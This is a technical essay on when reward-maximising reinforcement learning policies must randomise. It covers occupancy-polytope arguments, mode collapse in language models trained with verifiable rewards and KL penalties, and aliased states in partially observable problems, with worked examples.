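# When reward-optimal behaviour must be random: partial observability, games and adversaries

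## Why maximising a fixed reward favours a single behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. In each situation, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action probability 1 in every such situation, and stochastic otherwise. A policy's expected return is the average total reward the agent collects by following it, and the usual goal of training is to maximise this return.

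Randomness is useful during training, because an agent that never tries anything new learns little. Once training is over, the best policy in most textbook problems no longer needs it. Some researchers go further and make the collapse claim, which is that maximising one fixed expected reward drives a policy towards a single behaviour. This matters to people who train language models, since they often want many different good answers to a question. The mathematics behind the claim is short, but it relies on conditions that can fail when an agent cannot tell two situations apart or when it faces an opponent who learns its habits.

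### One choice among three actions

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. If it takes them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its expected reward is p₁ + 0.9p₂. Choosing between the first two actions with a fair coin gives an expected reward of 0.95, while always taking the first gives 1.

No mixture of the three actions can have an expected reward above 1, because expected reward is a weighted average of the three rewards and an average never exceeds its largest item. Any probability on the second or third action pulls the average below 1, so always taking the first action is the only optimum. This is true however small the gap between the rewards is. If the second action's reward were 0.999999, the optimal policy would still never take it, because expected reward contains no term for variety that could offset the loss.

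If the second action also gives a reward of 1, every split of probability between the first two actions yields exactly 1, so the optimum is no longer unique.

### Many choices in sequence

Most problems involve more than one choice, and early choices affect later ones. The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent observes which state it is in.

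A small example shows why the averaging argument does not apply directly here. In the first state, the agent goes left or right. Going right gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Going left gives no reward and leads to a second state, where opening a box gives a reward of 1 and leaving it shut gives 0. A policy that goes left with probability p and opens the box with probability q has expected return 0.5(1 − p) + pq. Because of the product pq, the return is not an average weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The return is 0.5 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1, but at the midpoint, p = q = 0.5, it is 0.5 rather than their average of 0.75.

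Return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often each state-action pair occurs. In the example, the measure has four entries: 1 − p for going right, p for going left, pq for opening the box and p(1 − q) for leaving it shut. Return is 0.5 times the first entry plus the third. The feasible occupancy measures form a triangle whose corners are "go right", "go left and open" and "go left and leave shut", with returns 0.5, 1 and 0. The two-step problem is now a single choice among three complete behaviours, so the averaging argument works again.

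For a task with a fixed number of steps, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines the occupancy measure as the probability that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. Expected return is the sum of occupancy times reward over all states, actions and steps. An occupancy measure is feasible if it has no negative entries, its totals at the first step match the starting state, and as much probability leaves each state as arrives there. These constraints are all linear. Dividing the entry for each action by the total for its state at each step turns an occupancy measure back into a policy.

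Finitely many linear constraints of this kind enclose a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. A policy that randomises between two actions in a state it visits is not at a corner, because its occupancy measure lies on the line between those of two other policies, one that always takes the first action there and one that always takes the second. Conversely, suppose the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy were an average of two others. Entries cannot be negative, so both of the others would have to be zero wherever the deterministic one is zero. Their policies would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three occupancy measures would be the same. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives much the same proof, and *Lossless First-Action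 Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses the result for tasks of fixed length.

The same result holds for tasks that never end. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study long-run average cost in MDPs with finitely many states and actions. They assume that every policy with a fixed rule eventually settles into one recurring set of states. Then the corners of the occupancy polytope are exactly the deterministic policies, and neighbouring corners choose different actions in exactly one state. Their theorem also covers policies that remember the entire past. These policies reach only occupancy measures that memoryless policies can also reach, so an agent that sees the full state gains nothing from memory.

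A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum on a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or, when every behaviour earns the same, the whole polytope. Every face has at least one corner, so every such MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Existence is weaker than collapse

The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but random policies can be optimal too. If the optimal face is an edge, the two deterministic policies at its ends are optimal, and so is every mixture along the edge between them. In the example with the box, raising the reward for going right from 0.5 to 1 produces such an edge, and a policy that goes left half the time and always opens the box is then optimal.

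The weaker statement is easily mistaken for the stronger one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to its proposition on mode collapse, "any optimal solution" puts probability 1 on a single correct response. This is false when a question has more than one correct response. The paper's appendix correctly states that any distribution over correct responses satisfies the optimality conditions, and that these distributions form a face of the probability simplex.

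When a checker scores each output 0 or 1, many outputs usually tie for the highest reward, which would be rare if rewards could take any value. A mathematics problem, for example, may have thousands of correct write-ups that all score 1. As Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, infinitely many distributions maximise expected reward when there are such ties, so expected reward alone cannot single one out. A model that always prints the same correct proof gets the same score as one that keeps all the variety of correct proofs it had before training.

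Yet concentration happens in practice. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a standard method for verifiable rewards, its average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Two recent papers offer different explanations, though they are often read as the same result.

### What the KL-regularised optimum looks like

Trainers of language models usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, commonly the model as it was before this stage of training, so that the text stays coherent. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and R(y) is the reward of answer y, they maximise the expected value of R(y) minus β × KL(π‖π_ref).

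GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a perfect optimiser would end up with. The answer is a known formula. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Dymetman's derivation shows why. For any policy, the regularised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and this distribution. The divergence is zero only when the two coincide, so the optimum is unique. For two answers y₁ and y₂ the normalising constant cancels, and the optimal odds between them are

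(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

The odds of one answer over another therefore grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.01, and β is 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds favour the higher-reward answer by exp(0.01/0.001) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If the rewards differ by 0.1, the odds are e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1.

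The actions that pay 1, 0.9 and 0 behave as follows if all three are equally likely under the reference.

| β | Probability of the action paying 1 | Probability of the action paying 0.9 | Probability of the action paying 0 | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.162 | 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 | 0.973 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | above 0.9999 |

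If two answers earn the same reward, however, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds stay the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. An answer that was fifteen times more likely than an equally correct rival remains fifteen times more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because their informal test for a diverse solution is that all high-reward answers should have high probability. That is a reasonable goal, but it means they use the same word for two different things: a 15-to-1 split that training created and one that it left unchanged.

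*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training a model against a checker of its reasoning steps, derives the same formula but draws the opposite conclusion, that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". It observes that every answer possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. The two papers agree on the mathematics. The optimum is always stochastic, but at small β an answer may turn up only once in 10⁴³ tries.

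The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is trivially true of the optimum, which depends only on the objective. It is less clearly true of trained models, as one of the paper's experiments shows. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. The formula predicts that the odds between the two should stay the same as in the reference model. Instead, across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the reference model already favoured. The optimum explains a preference for 1 but not why that preference became a near-certainty, so something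 in the training process must have contributed.

### How the optimiser breaks ties

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study that path in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They reduce the problem to one choice among outcomes with fixed rewards. The policy stores a number for each outcome, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Training is gradient flow, an idealisation in which the logits move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

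Differentiating the expected reward shows that the logit of outcome i changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where the advantage aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. Subtracting the rates for outcomes i and j gives the theorem that the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ. Because each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, the more probable of two outcomes with the same positive advantage gains faster. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop that ends, irreversibly, with all the probability on one outcome. They call this collapse inevitable whether or not the rewards are equal, and in the abstract they call it independent of the optimisation algorithm.

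The theorem is correct. The conclusions drawn from it are too strong, in different ways for unequal and for equal rewards.

We start with unequal rewards. Three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The average reward is 0.86. The logit of the best action rises at 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007 and that of the second-best at 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036, so the second-best action extends its lead at first, as the feedback argument predicts. But as the third action becomes less likely, the average reward rises above 0.9. From then on, the second-best action has a negative advantage and loses ground. Exact gradient flow ends on the action with reward 1. The starting probabilities can delay this outcome, for a ruinously long time in practice, but the rewards determine which action wins here.

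Equal rewards are the harder test. Let the three outcomes pay 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is p₁ + p₂ = 1 − p₃, so both good outcomes have advantage p₃, and the theorem gives

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) × p₃.

If the first outcome is a little likelier than the second, the right-hand side is positive and the lead widens. An exact tie would persist, but any disturbance upsets it. The rate also shrinks as p₃ does, and one might hope that the lead stops growing once the bad outcome is gone. It slows down without stopping. Solving the equations from a start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives this path:

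| Expected reward reached | p₁ | p₂ | Odds of first to second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 (start) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.712 | 0.278 | 2.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.151 | 5.6 |
| 0.9999 | 0.939 | 0.061 | 15.5 |

In the limit, the probability of the second outcome goes to zero. So Sinha and colleagues are right that this optimiser collapses a tie to one outcome, although the odds grow only as the square root of training time, not exponentially. Most of the collapse happens late in training, when there is almost no reward left to gain.

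Suppose we keep the same example and starting policy but switch the optimiser to natural gradient ascent. This method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, whereas the plain method measures the change in the logits. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax policy, this cancels the multiplier pᵢ, so each logit moves at the speed aᵢ, up to a shift common to all logits that doesn't affect the probabilities. The logarithm of p₁/p₂ then changes at the rate a₁ − a₂, which equals the difference between the two rewards. Since the rewards are equal, the odds stay at 4 to 3 and the probabilities approach 4/7, 3/7 and 0. The resulting policy is still stochastic and earns the full reward of 1.

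The two runs have the same rewards, starting point and objective. The tie breaks in one and survives in the other because they use different optimisers. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe the log-ratio as evolving linearly in the reward difference, but that is the law for natural gradient, under which ties survive, and their theorem gives a different law.

The effect still matters in practice because the methods in common use behave more like the plain gradient than the natural one. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy in a grid world with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that scores each sampled attempt against the average of its group, and added a bonus for randomness. The policy found both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly every run went to the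 one with 35 paths. Anyone who trains a language model this way should expect it to lose variety, though expected reward alone is not the cause.

### The two conditions

The collapse claim therefore holds in a strong form when rewards are unequal, but only for particular optimisers when rewards are tied. A policy doesn't have to randomise to earn the most in either case. A constraint on a second quantity can change that. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, show that with J constraints the solution is a mixture of up to J + 1 deterministic policies. Without such constraints, the argument for a deterministic optimum depends on two assumptions.

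One condition the proof requires is that the reward for an outcome does not depend on the policy that produced it. Return is linear in the occupancy measure only if rewards stay fixed as the policy varies. Suppose instead that each of two actions gives a reward of 1 minus the probability with which the agent chooses it. A policy that takes the first action with probability p then has an expected reward of p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). Both deterministic policies get 0, while choosing between the actions with a fair coin gets 0.5. An opponent who watches the agent and adapts can produce rewards of this sort.

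Of the two remedies for collapse, one keeps rewards fixed and the other does not. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference model, by just enough to equalise the odds in the formula above. In its idealised form, this bonus depends on the reference model and not on the policy in training, so rewards stay fixed and the KL penalty spreads probability across the good answers. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward of each outcome by the policy's own probability of producing it, so rewards change as the policy does. The stable policy then produces each outcome with probability proportional to its original reward, so rewards of 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. On the causal inference puzzles in HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid hypotheses, this raised the share of valid hypotheses that a trained model recovered from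 16% to 44%. However, the method lowers the average original reward when the positive rewards differ. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the stable policy takes the first two actions with probabilities 0.526 and 0.474 and averages 0.953, while a policy that always took the first action would get 1.

The other assumption, the separate-choice condition, is that the policy can choose its action in each state independently of its action in every other state. This fails if two states must share one set of action probabilities, perhaps because they look identical to the agent. The feasible occupancy measures are then only part of the polytope, often a curved part. The deterministic policy at the best corner may lie outside that part, so the best remaining policy can be stochastic.

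A deterministic policy can still earn the full reward when the separate-choice condition fails. In Dymetman's toy experiment, a policy writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward of 1 if the last token equals the first. The condition fails because the policy sees only the middle token when it chooses the last one. Writing 0 every time still earns the full reward, and with a weak KL penalty, gradient ascent converged to this policy, putting over 99% of its probability on the sequence 0, 0, 0. The policy could also have earned the full reward by choosing the first token at random and copying it twice. With suitable probabilities for the three tokens, this would have stayed closer to the reference model and so scored higher on the experiment's objective, which includes the KL penalty.

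## Two states that look the same to the agent

Dymetman's policy did not need randomness because writing 0 was a good choice in every situation, including those it could not distinguish. The problem is harder when the action that earns reward in one state loses the same amount in another state that looks identical.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan constructed the standard example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees an observation instead of the full state. Each state produces each observation with a fixed probability. States are aliased if they can produce the same observation. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation, so it has to treat aliased states alike.

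### The two-state problem

The example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, A and B. The agent sees the same observation in both states. In state 1, B moves the agent to state 2 and gives a reward of +R, while A leaves it in state 1 and gives −R. In state 2 the actions swap roles, so A moves the agent to state 1 and gives +R, while B leaves it in state 2 and gives −R. The agent therefore gains R whenever it changes state and loses R whenever it stays.

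Let R be 1 and the discount factor be 0.9, so that a reward t steps in the future counts 0.9ᵗ as much as a reward now. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that could see the state would change state at every step and earn 10.

With one observation and two actions, there are only two deterministic memoryless policies, "always A" and "always B". Suppose the agent always takes A and starts in state 2. The first step gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 1, where A gives −1 at every later step. The return is 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1 − 9 = −8. If the agent starts in state 1, the reward is −1 at every step and the return is −10. "Always B" gives the same returns with the states swapped, so no deterministic memoryless policy does better than −8.

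If the agent instead chooses between moving and staying by tossing a fair coin at every step, its expected reward is 0 in either state, so its return is 0. This is 8 more than the return of the best deterministic memoryless policy. Every return in the example is proportional to R, so increasing R can make this advantage arbitrarily large.

A fixed schedule does better still. If the agent alternates between A and B, at worst its first action is wrong. It then loses 1 at the first step and gains 1 at every later step, for a return of −1 + 9 = 8. But a memoryless policy cannot alternate, because the agent would have to know the time or remember its last action.

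| Policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the state, always changes it | 10 | 10 |
| Always A | −10 | −8 |
| Always B | −8 | −10 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates, starting with A | 8 | 10 |

The fixed-reward condition holds here, since each reward depends only on the state and the action. The separate-choice condition fails, because the agent can't tell the two states apart and so must choose A with the same probability in both. If it could see the state, it would choose B in state 1 and A in state 2.

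### Why reward alone favours one half

Let p be the probability that the agent chooses A. From either state, A leads to state 1 and B leads to state 2, so after the first step the agent is in state 1 with probability p and in state 2 with probability 1 − p.

In state 1 the expected reward is R(1 − p) − Rp = R(1 − 2p). In state 2 it is Rp − R(1 − p) = −R(1 − 2p). Weighting each by the time the agent spends in that state gives the long-run average reward per step:

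pR(1 − 2p) − (1 − p)R(1 − 2p) = −R(1 − 2p)².

The average reward is −R at p = 0 and at p = 1, and it reaches its maximum of 0 only at p = 1/2. With R = 1, a policy that takes A nine times in ten averages −0.64, because it spends nine-tenths of its time in state 1, where A is the wrong action. Favouring B likewise keeps the agent mostly in state 2, where B is the wrong action.

The slope of the average reward is 4R(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above, so an optimiser that follows the slope moves p towards one half. The objective has no entropy bonus (an extra reward for randomness that trainers often add) and no KL penalty. For a softmax policy, the slope with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) times as large, so a nearly deterministic policy moves slowly at first. At p = 0.001 and R = 1, the slope is about 0.004. Plain gradient flow still reaches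 one half from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, whereas in the previous section the same optimiser broke a tie between two equally good outcomes.

Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, ran this problem with R = 1. They started the policy with probabilities of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and over 50,000 steps both approached one half. Their algorithm kept the probability of every action at or above 0.02 so that the agent continued to explore, but this floor cannot explain the result, because both probabilities started above it.

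The algorithm was a variant of one by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. In an ordinary MDP, one can improve a policy by finding the best action in each state and switching to it completely. In the two-state problem, this procedure alternates forever between the two worst policies. When p is 0.9, the agent is mostly in state 1, so B looks better. If the agent switches to B completely, it gets stuck in state 2, where A looks better, and the next switch takes it back to state 1. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that a small enough increase in the probability of the better-looking action raises the average reward, because the mix of states behind each observation then barely changes. Repeating these small increases leads to a local maximum, which in this problem is choosing A and B with equal probability.

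Randomness also helped in a more practical problem. Williams and Singh simulated a queue in which jobs of three types arrive and the agent sends each to one of three servers. Each server is fastest at one type of job and holds at most ten jobs. The agent sees only the type of the new job, so a full server looks the same as an empty one. According to Williams and Singh, the best deterministic policy sends every job to the server that specialises in it. That policy placed 87% of jobs successfully, while the learned stochastic policy placed 95%. Half of all arrivals were of the first type, and the learned policy sent about a quarter of these to the server for the rarest type, which presumably kept the busiest server from filling up.

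### When the best mixture is not fifty-fifty

One half is the best value of p for the long-run average, but discounted return also depends on where the agent starts. From state 1, with R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the return is

(1 − 2p) − 9(1 − 2p)².

The first term is the expected reward of the first step, and the second is the discounted value of all later steps. The return is highest at p = 17/36, or about 0.472, where it is about 0.028. From state 2 the best p is 19/36. An agent that knows its starting state should slightly favour the action rewarded there. If both starts are equally likely, the first terms cancel and the best p is again one half.

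Heavier discounting shifts the best policy further towards B for an agent that starts in state 1. At a discount factor of 1/3 or less, the agent does best by always taking B, because it collects 1 immediately and the later losses are discounted too heavily to make randomising worthwhile. Aliasing therefore makes randomness necessary only if the agent returns to the ambiguous observation often enough and those later visits matter enough.

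Singh and colleagues use two further examples to show that a problem with hidden states may have no single memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, whereas an MDP always has one. They recommend average reward per step as the objective for these problems, because it doesn't depend on the starting state as long as the agent can reach every state from every other.

### The shape of the feasible set

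If the agent can see the state, the occupancy polytope of the two-state problem, measured by long-run shares of time, is a triangle. Two corners correspond to staying in state 1 or state 2 forever, each with an average reward of −R. The third corresponds to switching states at every step, with an average reward of +R.

An agent that cannot see the state reaches much less of the triangle. With probability p for A, it spends

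- a share p² of its time taking A in state 1,
- a share p(1 − p) taking B in state 1,
- a share p(1 − p) taking A in state 2,
- a share (1 − p)² taking B in state 2.

As p runs from 0 to 1, these four numbers trace a curve from one losing corner to the other. The curve bends towards the winning corner but never reaches it. The agent does best at p = 1/2, where each share is a quarter.

The curve is not convex, so a straight line between two of its points can leave it. For example, no value of p produces the point halfway between the two losing corners, where the agent would spend half its time taking A in state 1 and half taking B in state 2. An agent could produce this point on average by tossing a coin once at the start and repeating the chosen action forever, but its average reward would still be −R. The fair-coin policy earns more only because the agent tosses again at every step.

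Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay work out this geometry for POMDPs in general in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015). Aliasing puts a quadratic constraint on the occupancy measure, so the feasible set is generally not convex, and the average reward can be highest at a point that no deterministic policy produces.

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, write the constraints out as polynomials. For an agent with two actions that always sees the same observation, the condition for any two states is that

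(share of A in state 1) × (share of B in state 2) = (share of B in state 1) × (share of A in state 2).

The four shares listed above satisfy the condition, since both products equal p²(1 − p)². At the winning corner, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/4, so the condition fails.

Curved feasible sets also make a good policy harder to find. Müller and Montúfar give examples with this kind of agent in which both deterministic policies are local maxima and the reward has further critical points between them. A learner that follows the gradient can then stop at an inferior policy. Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, also use polynomial constraints to describe the set of values that memoryless policies can achieve from each starting state. They find that isolated local maxima can appear and that these depend on the starting-state probabilities.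 The two-state problem is easier because its average reward has a single peak.

### How much randomness a policy needs

Most observations in a realistic problem are unambiguous, so an agent rarely has to randomise everywhere. Montúfar and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of numbered cells. The agent moves north, east, south or west and senses only the walls around its cell. Reaching cell 5, 11 or 13 sends it back to cell 1, but only cell 13 gives a reward. Cells 3 and 9 have the same walls, so the agent can't tell them apart. If it always makes the same move when it senses those walls, it loops and never reaches cell 13. The best memoryless policy chooses randomly between east and west in those two cells.

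Their main theorem limits how much of this randomness is necessary. Let U be the set of observations that more than one state can produce, and let A be the set of actions. Vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. Every POMDP with finitely many states, observations and actions then has an optimal memoryless policy whose randomness, in the sense defined next, is at most

|U| × (|A| − 1).

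A deterministic policy gives exactly one action a positive probability at each observation. The theorem shows that an optimal policy needs at most |U|(|A| − 1) positive probabilities beyond those, but it doesn't determine how large they should be.

In the two-state problem, U has one member and A has two, so the bound is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 extra action, which is the number the fair coin uses. The bound rules out no policies here, because a policy with one observation and two actions has only one free number. It is much more useful in the maze, which has ten observations, two of them ambiguous, and four actions. A general memoryless policy there has 10 × 3 = 30 free numbers, while the bound is 2 × 3 = 6.

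The proof fixes the action probabilities at the ambiguous observations and lets everything else vary. This leaves a convex piece of the feasible set, to which the corner argument for MDPs applies. Each piece therefore has a best policy that randomises only as much as the ambiguous observations require, and the best of these policies is optimal overall.

Montúfar and colleagues prove with a second example that no smaller bound holds in general. The agent moves along a corridor of K steps, each requiring a different one of K actions. Any wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Reaching the end gives a reward of 1 and also sends the agent back. All positions look the same to the agent, so it can reach the end only if it gives every action a positive probability.

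| Steps in corridor | Best probabilities of the actions, in order | Average reward | Average reward if the agent saw its position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.414, 0.586 | 0.146 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.274, 0.350, 0.376 | 0.026 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.210, 0.255, 0.266, 0.269 | 0.003 | 0.200 |

The later actions get higher probabilities because a mistake near the end loses more progress. Under heavy aliasing, even the best random policy can fall far short of what an agent with full information would earn. In the longest corridor in the table, it earns less than a sixtieth as much.

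Montúfar and colleagues then tested whether the bound helps a learner. They used a standard gradient method to train policies in the maze from five families, with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 free parameters, and repeated each run five times. The smallest family did very badly because it had to use the same action probabilities for every observation. The second did better but was still too restricted. The three largest could all represent a nearly optimal policy, and the one with 23 parameters learned fastest. This supports using the smallest family that contains a good policy, but it is weaker evidence for the bound itself, since the 23-parameter family was much larger than six dimensions and the experiment covered only one maze.

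Observations that only one state can produce need no randomness. Müller and Montúfar prove that for any policy there is another at least as good that is deterministic at all such observations. Montúfar and colleagues had already shown this by a different method, but the newer proof makes the reason easier to see. If we vary the action probabilities at one observation and hold the rest of the policy fixed, the return is a ratio of two polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that can produce the observation. With one such state, both polynomials are linear. Along a straight line between two policies, a ratio of linear functions either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays level, so one end of the line is at least as good as any point between. With two states the degree can be 2, so the return can peak between the ends, as −R(1 − 2p)² does.

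Even when the agent cannot tell two states apart, its best choice may be a single safe action. Suppose the two states are equally likely, the agent chooses only once, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Guessing then gives an average reward of −4.5, whether or not the agent randomizes. A third action that gives −1 in both states is better than any mixture of the two guesses, although an agent that could see the state would never take it.

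### What memory changes

The agent in these examples needs randomness only because it has no memory, which is an artificial restriction. If it could remember what it had done and seen, it could work out where it probably is and would not need to act randomly.

An agent with memory can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each state given all its past actions and observations. After every step it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future, so the agent can base its decisions on the belief alone. The POMDP then becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so it can tell these states apart, and some deterministic policy on beliefs is optimal.

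If the agent in the two-state problem starts with a belief of one half for each state, its first action earns 0 on average, whichever it picks. After that, it knows its state, because A always leads to state 1 and B to state 2. It can therefore take the opposite of its last action at every later step and gain 1 each time. Its expected return is 0 + 9 = 9, only 1 less than with full information, and it needs to remember just its last action.

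This works even if the agent is never certain of its state. Suppose every move goes wrong with probability 0.1, so that A leaves the agent in state 1 with probability 0.9 and in state 2 with probability 0.1, and B does the reverse. Rewards still depend only on the state and the chosen action. After taking A, the agent expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from B and −0.8 from A, so it should take B. Alternating is therefore still optimal and averages 0.8 per step. Uncertainty about the state is not enough to make randomising necessary. The memoryless agent has to randomise because it cannot use the information that its last action gave it.

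Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, give a short argument that for every random policy with full memory over a finite number of steps, some deterministic policy does at least as well. A computer that randomises draws its random numbers from a seed. Fixing the seed in advance makes the policy deterministic, because the same history then always leads to the same action. The random policy's return is the average over all seeds, so at least one seed must give a return at least that high.

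The same argument fails for a memoryless policy. With the seed fixed, the coin flips in the two-state problem become a list of actions, such as A, B, B, A. The agent sees the same observation at every step, so it can follow the list only if it has a step counter, which a memoryless policy lacks.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each by a clear margin. An agent whose memory cannot distinguish the two histories must do badly on at least one of them. Randomising can spread the loss between the two, but removing it requires memory. An agent that does well on nearly all such pairs must therefore have a memory that separates most of them.

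Williams and Singh ran one test in a small grid world where the agent senses only the walls to its east and west and whether it has reached one of two special squares. The best deterministic memoryless policy averaged a reward of 0.024 per step, while their learned random policy averaged 0.047. An earlier method with memory, by Parr and Russell, had reached 0.12. Randomness therefore nearly doubled the reward and closed about a quarter of the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the method with memory.

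### What memory costs

Remembering one action takes little memory, but remembering the full history takes far more. With four actions and ten observations, there are about 10¹⁶ possible histories after ten steps. A belief summarises a history as a list of probabilities, but these can take infinitely many values. Dobson and colleagues note that a sufficiently fine grid of beliefs can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

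According to Müller and Montúfar, finding the best policy with unlimited memory is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of storage. When the number of steps is infinite, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Restricting the agent to memoryless policies saves computation more reliably once the policy has been found, because the agent then only has to look up its current observation.

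These are worst cases, and Dobson and colleagues identify a large class of easier ones. A problem belongs to this class if someone could guess the current state from the current observation with at least some fixed probability of success, whatever the state is. The two-state problem belongs to it because guessing by coin toss is correct half the time in each state. For this class, their algorithm finds a deterministic policy that uses memory and is as close to optimal as one likes. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

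Belief tracking poses another problem for an agent that is still learning. Bayes' rule requires the probabilities that govern how actions change the state and how states produce observations. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, point out that a reinforcement learner usually doesn't know these probabilities. Common substitutes for the belief are a short window of recent observations or a neural network's compressed summary of the history.

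They propose a simpler substitute, a clock that restarts after a fixed number of steps. Their example is an endless row of cells in which the correct action changes from cell to cell in an irregular pattern and a mistake sends the agent back to the first cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best deterministic policy without a clock earns 4.022, while a policy that tracks beliefs earns 10. A clock with three settings raises the deterministic policy's return to 7.479, and one with nine raises it to 9.607. More settings don't always help, since four give only 6.184. In the two-state problem, a clock with two settings is enough because the agent can then alternate.

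### The case for deterministic policies

Randomness also has a practical disadvantage, because engineers who test a machine want it to act the same way each time it faces the same situation. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, argue for deterministic memoryless policies on these grounds, especially where predictability and safety are essential. They also doubt that random policies are better as often as the early literature suggested. They cite Cohen and Parmentier, whose memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value in 60% of a large set of test problems. This result is encouraging for memoryless policies, though the loss was larger in the other 40%.

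Their second argument is speed, and in their experiments their method was substantially faster than gradient methods. Gradient methods adjust many probabilities by small amounts, while van Zuijlen and Antunes choose the best action for each observation directly. They avoid the endless jumping described earlier by changing the policy at only one time step before re-evaluating it. They sweep forwards through the episode and then backwards, so each change requires little new calculation. The return never falls, and the procedure ends at a policy that no change at a single time step can improve.

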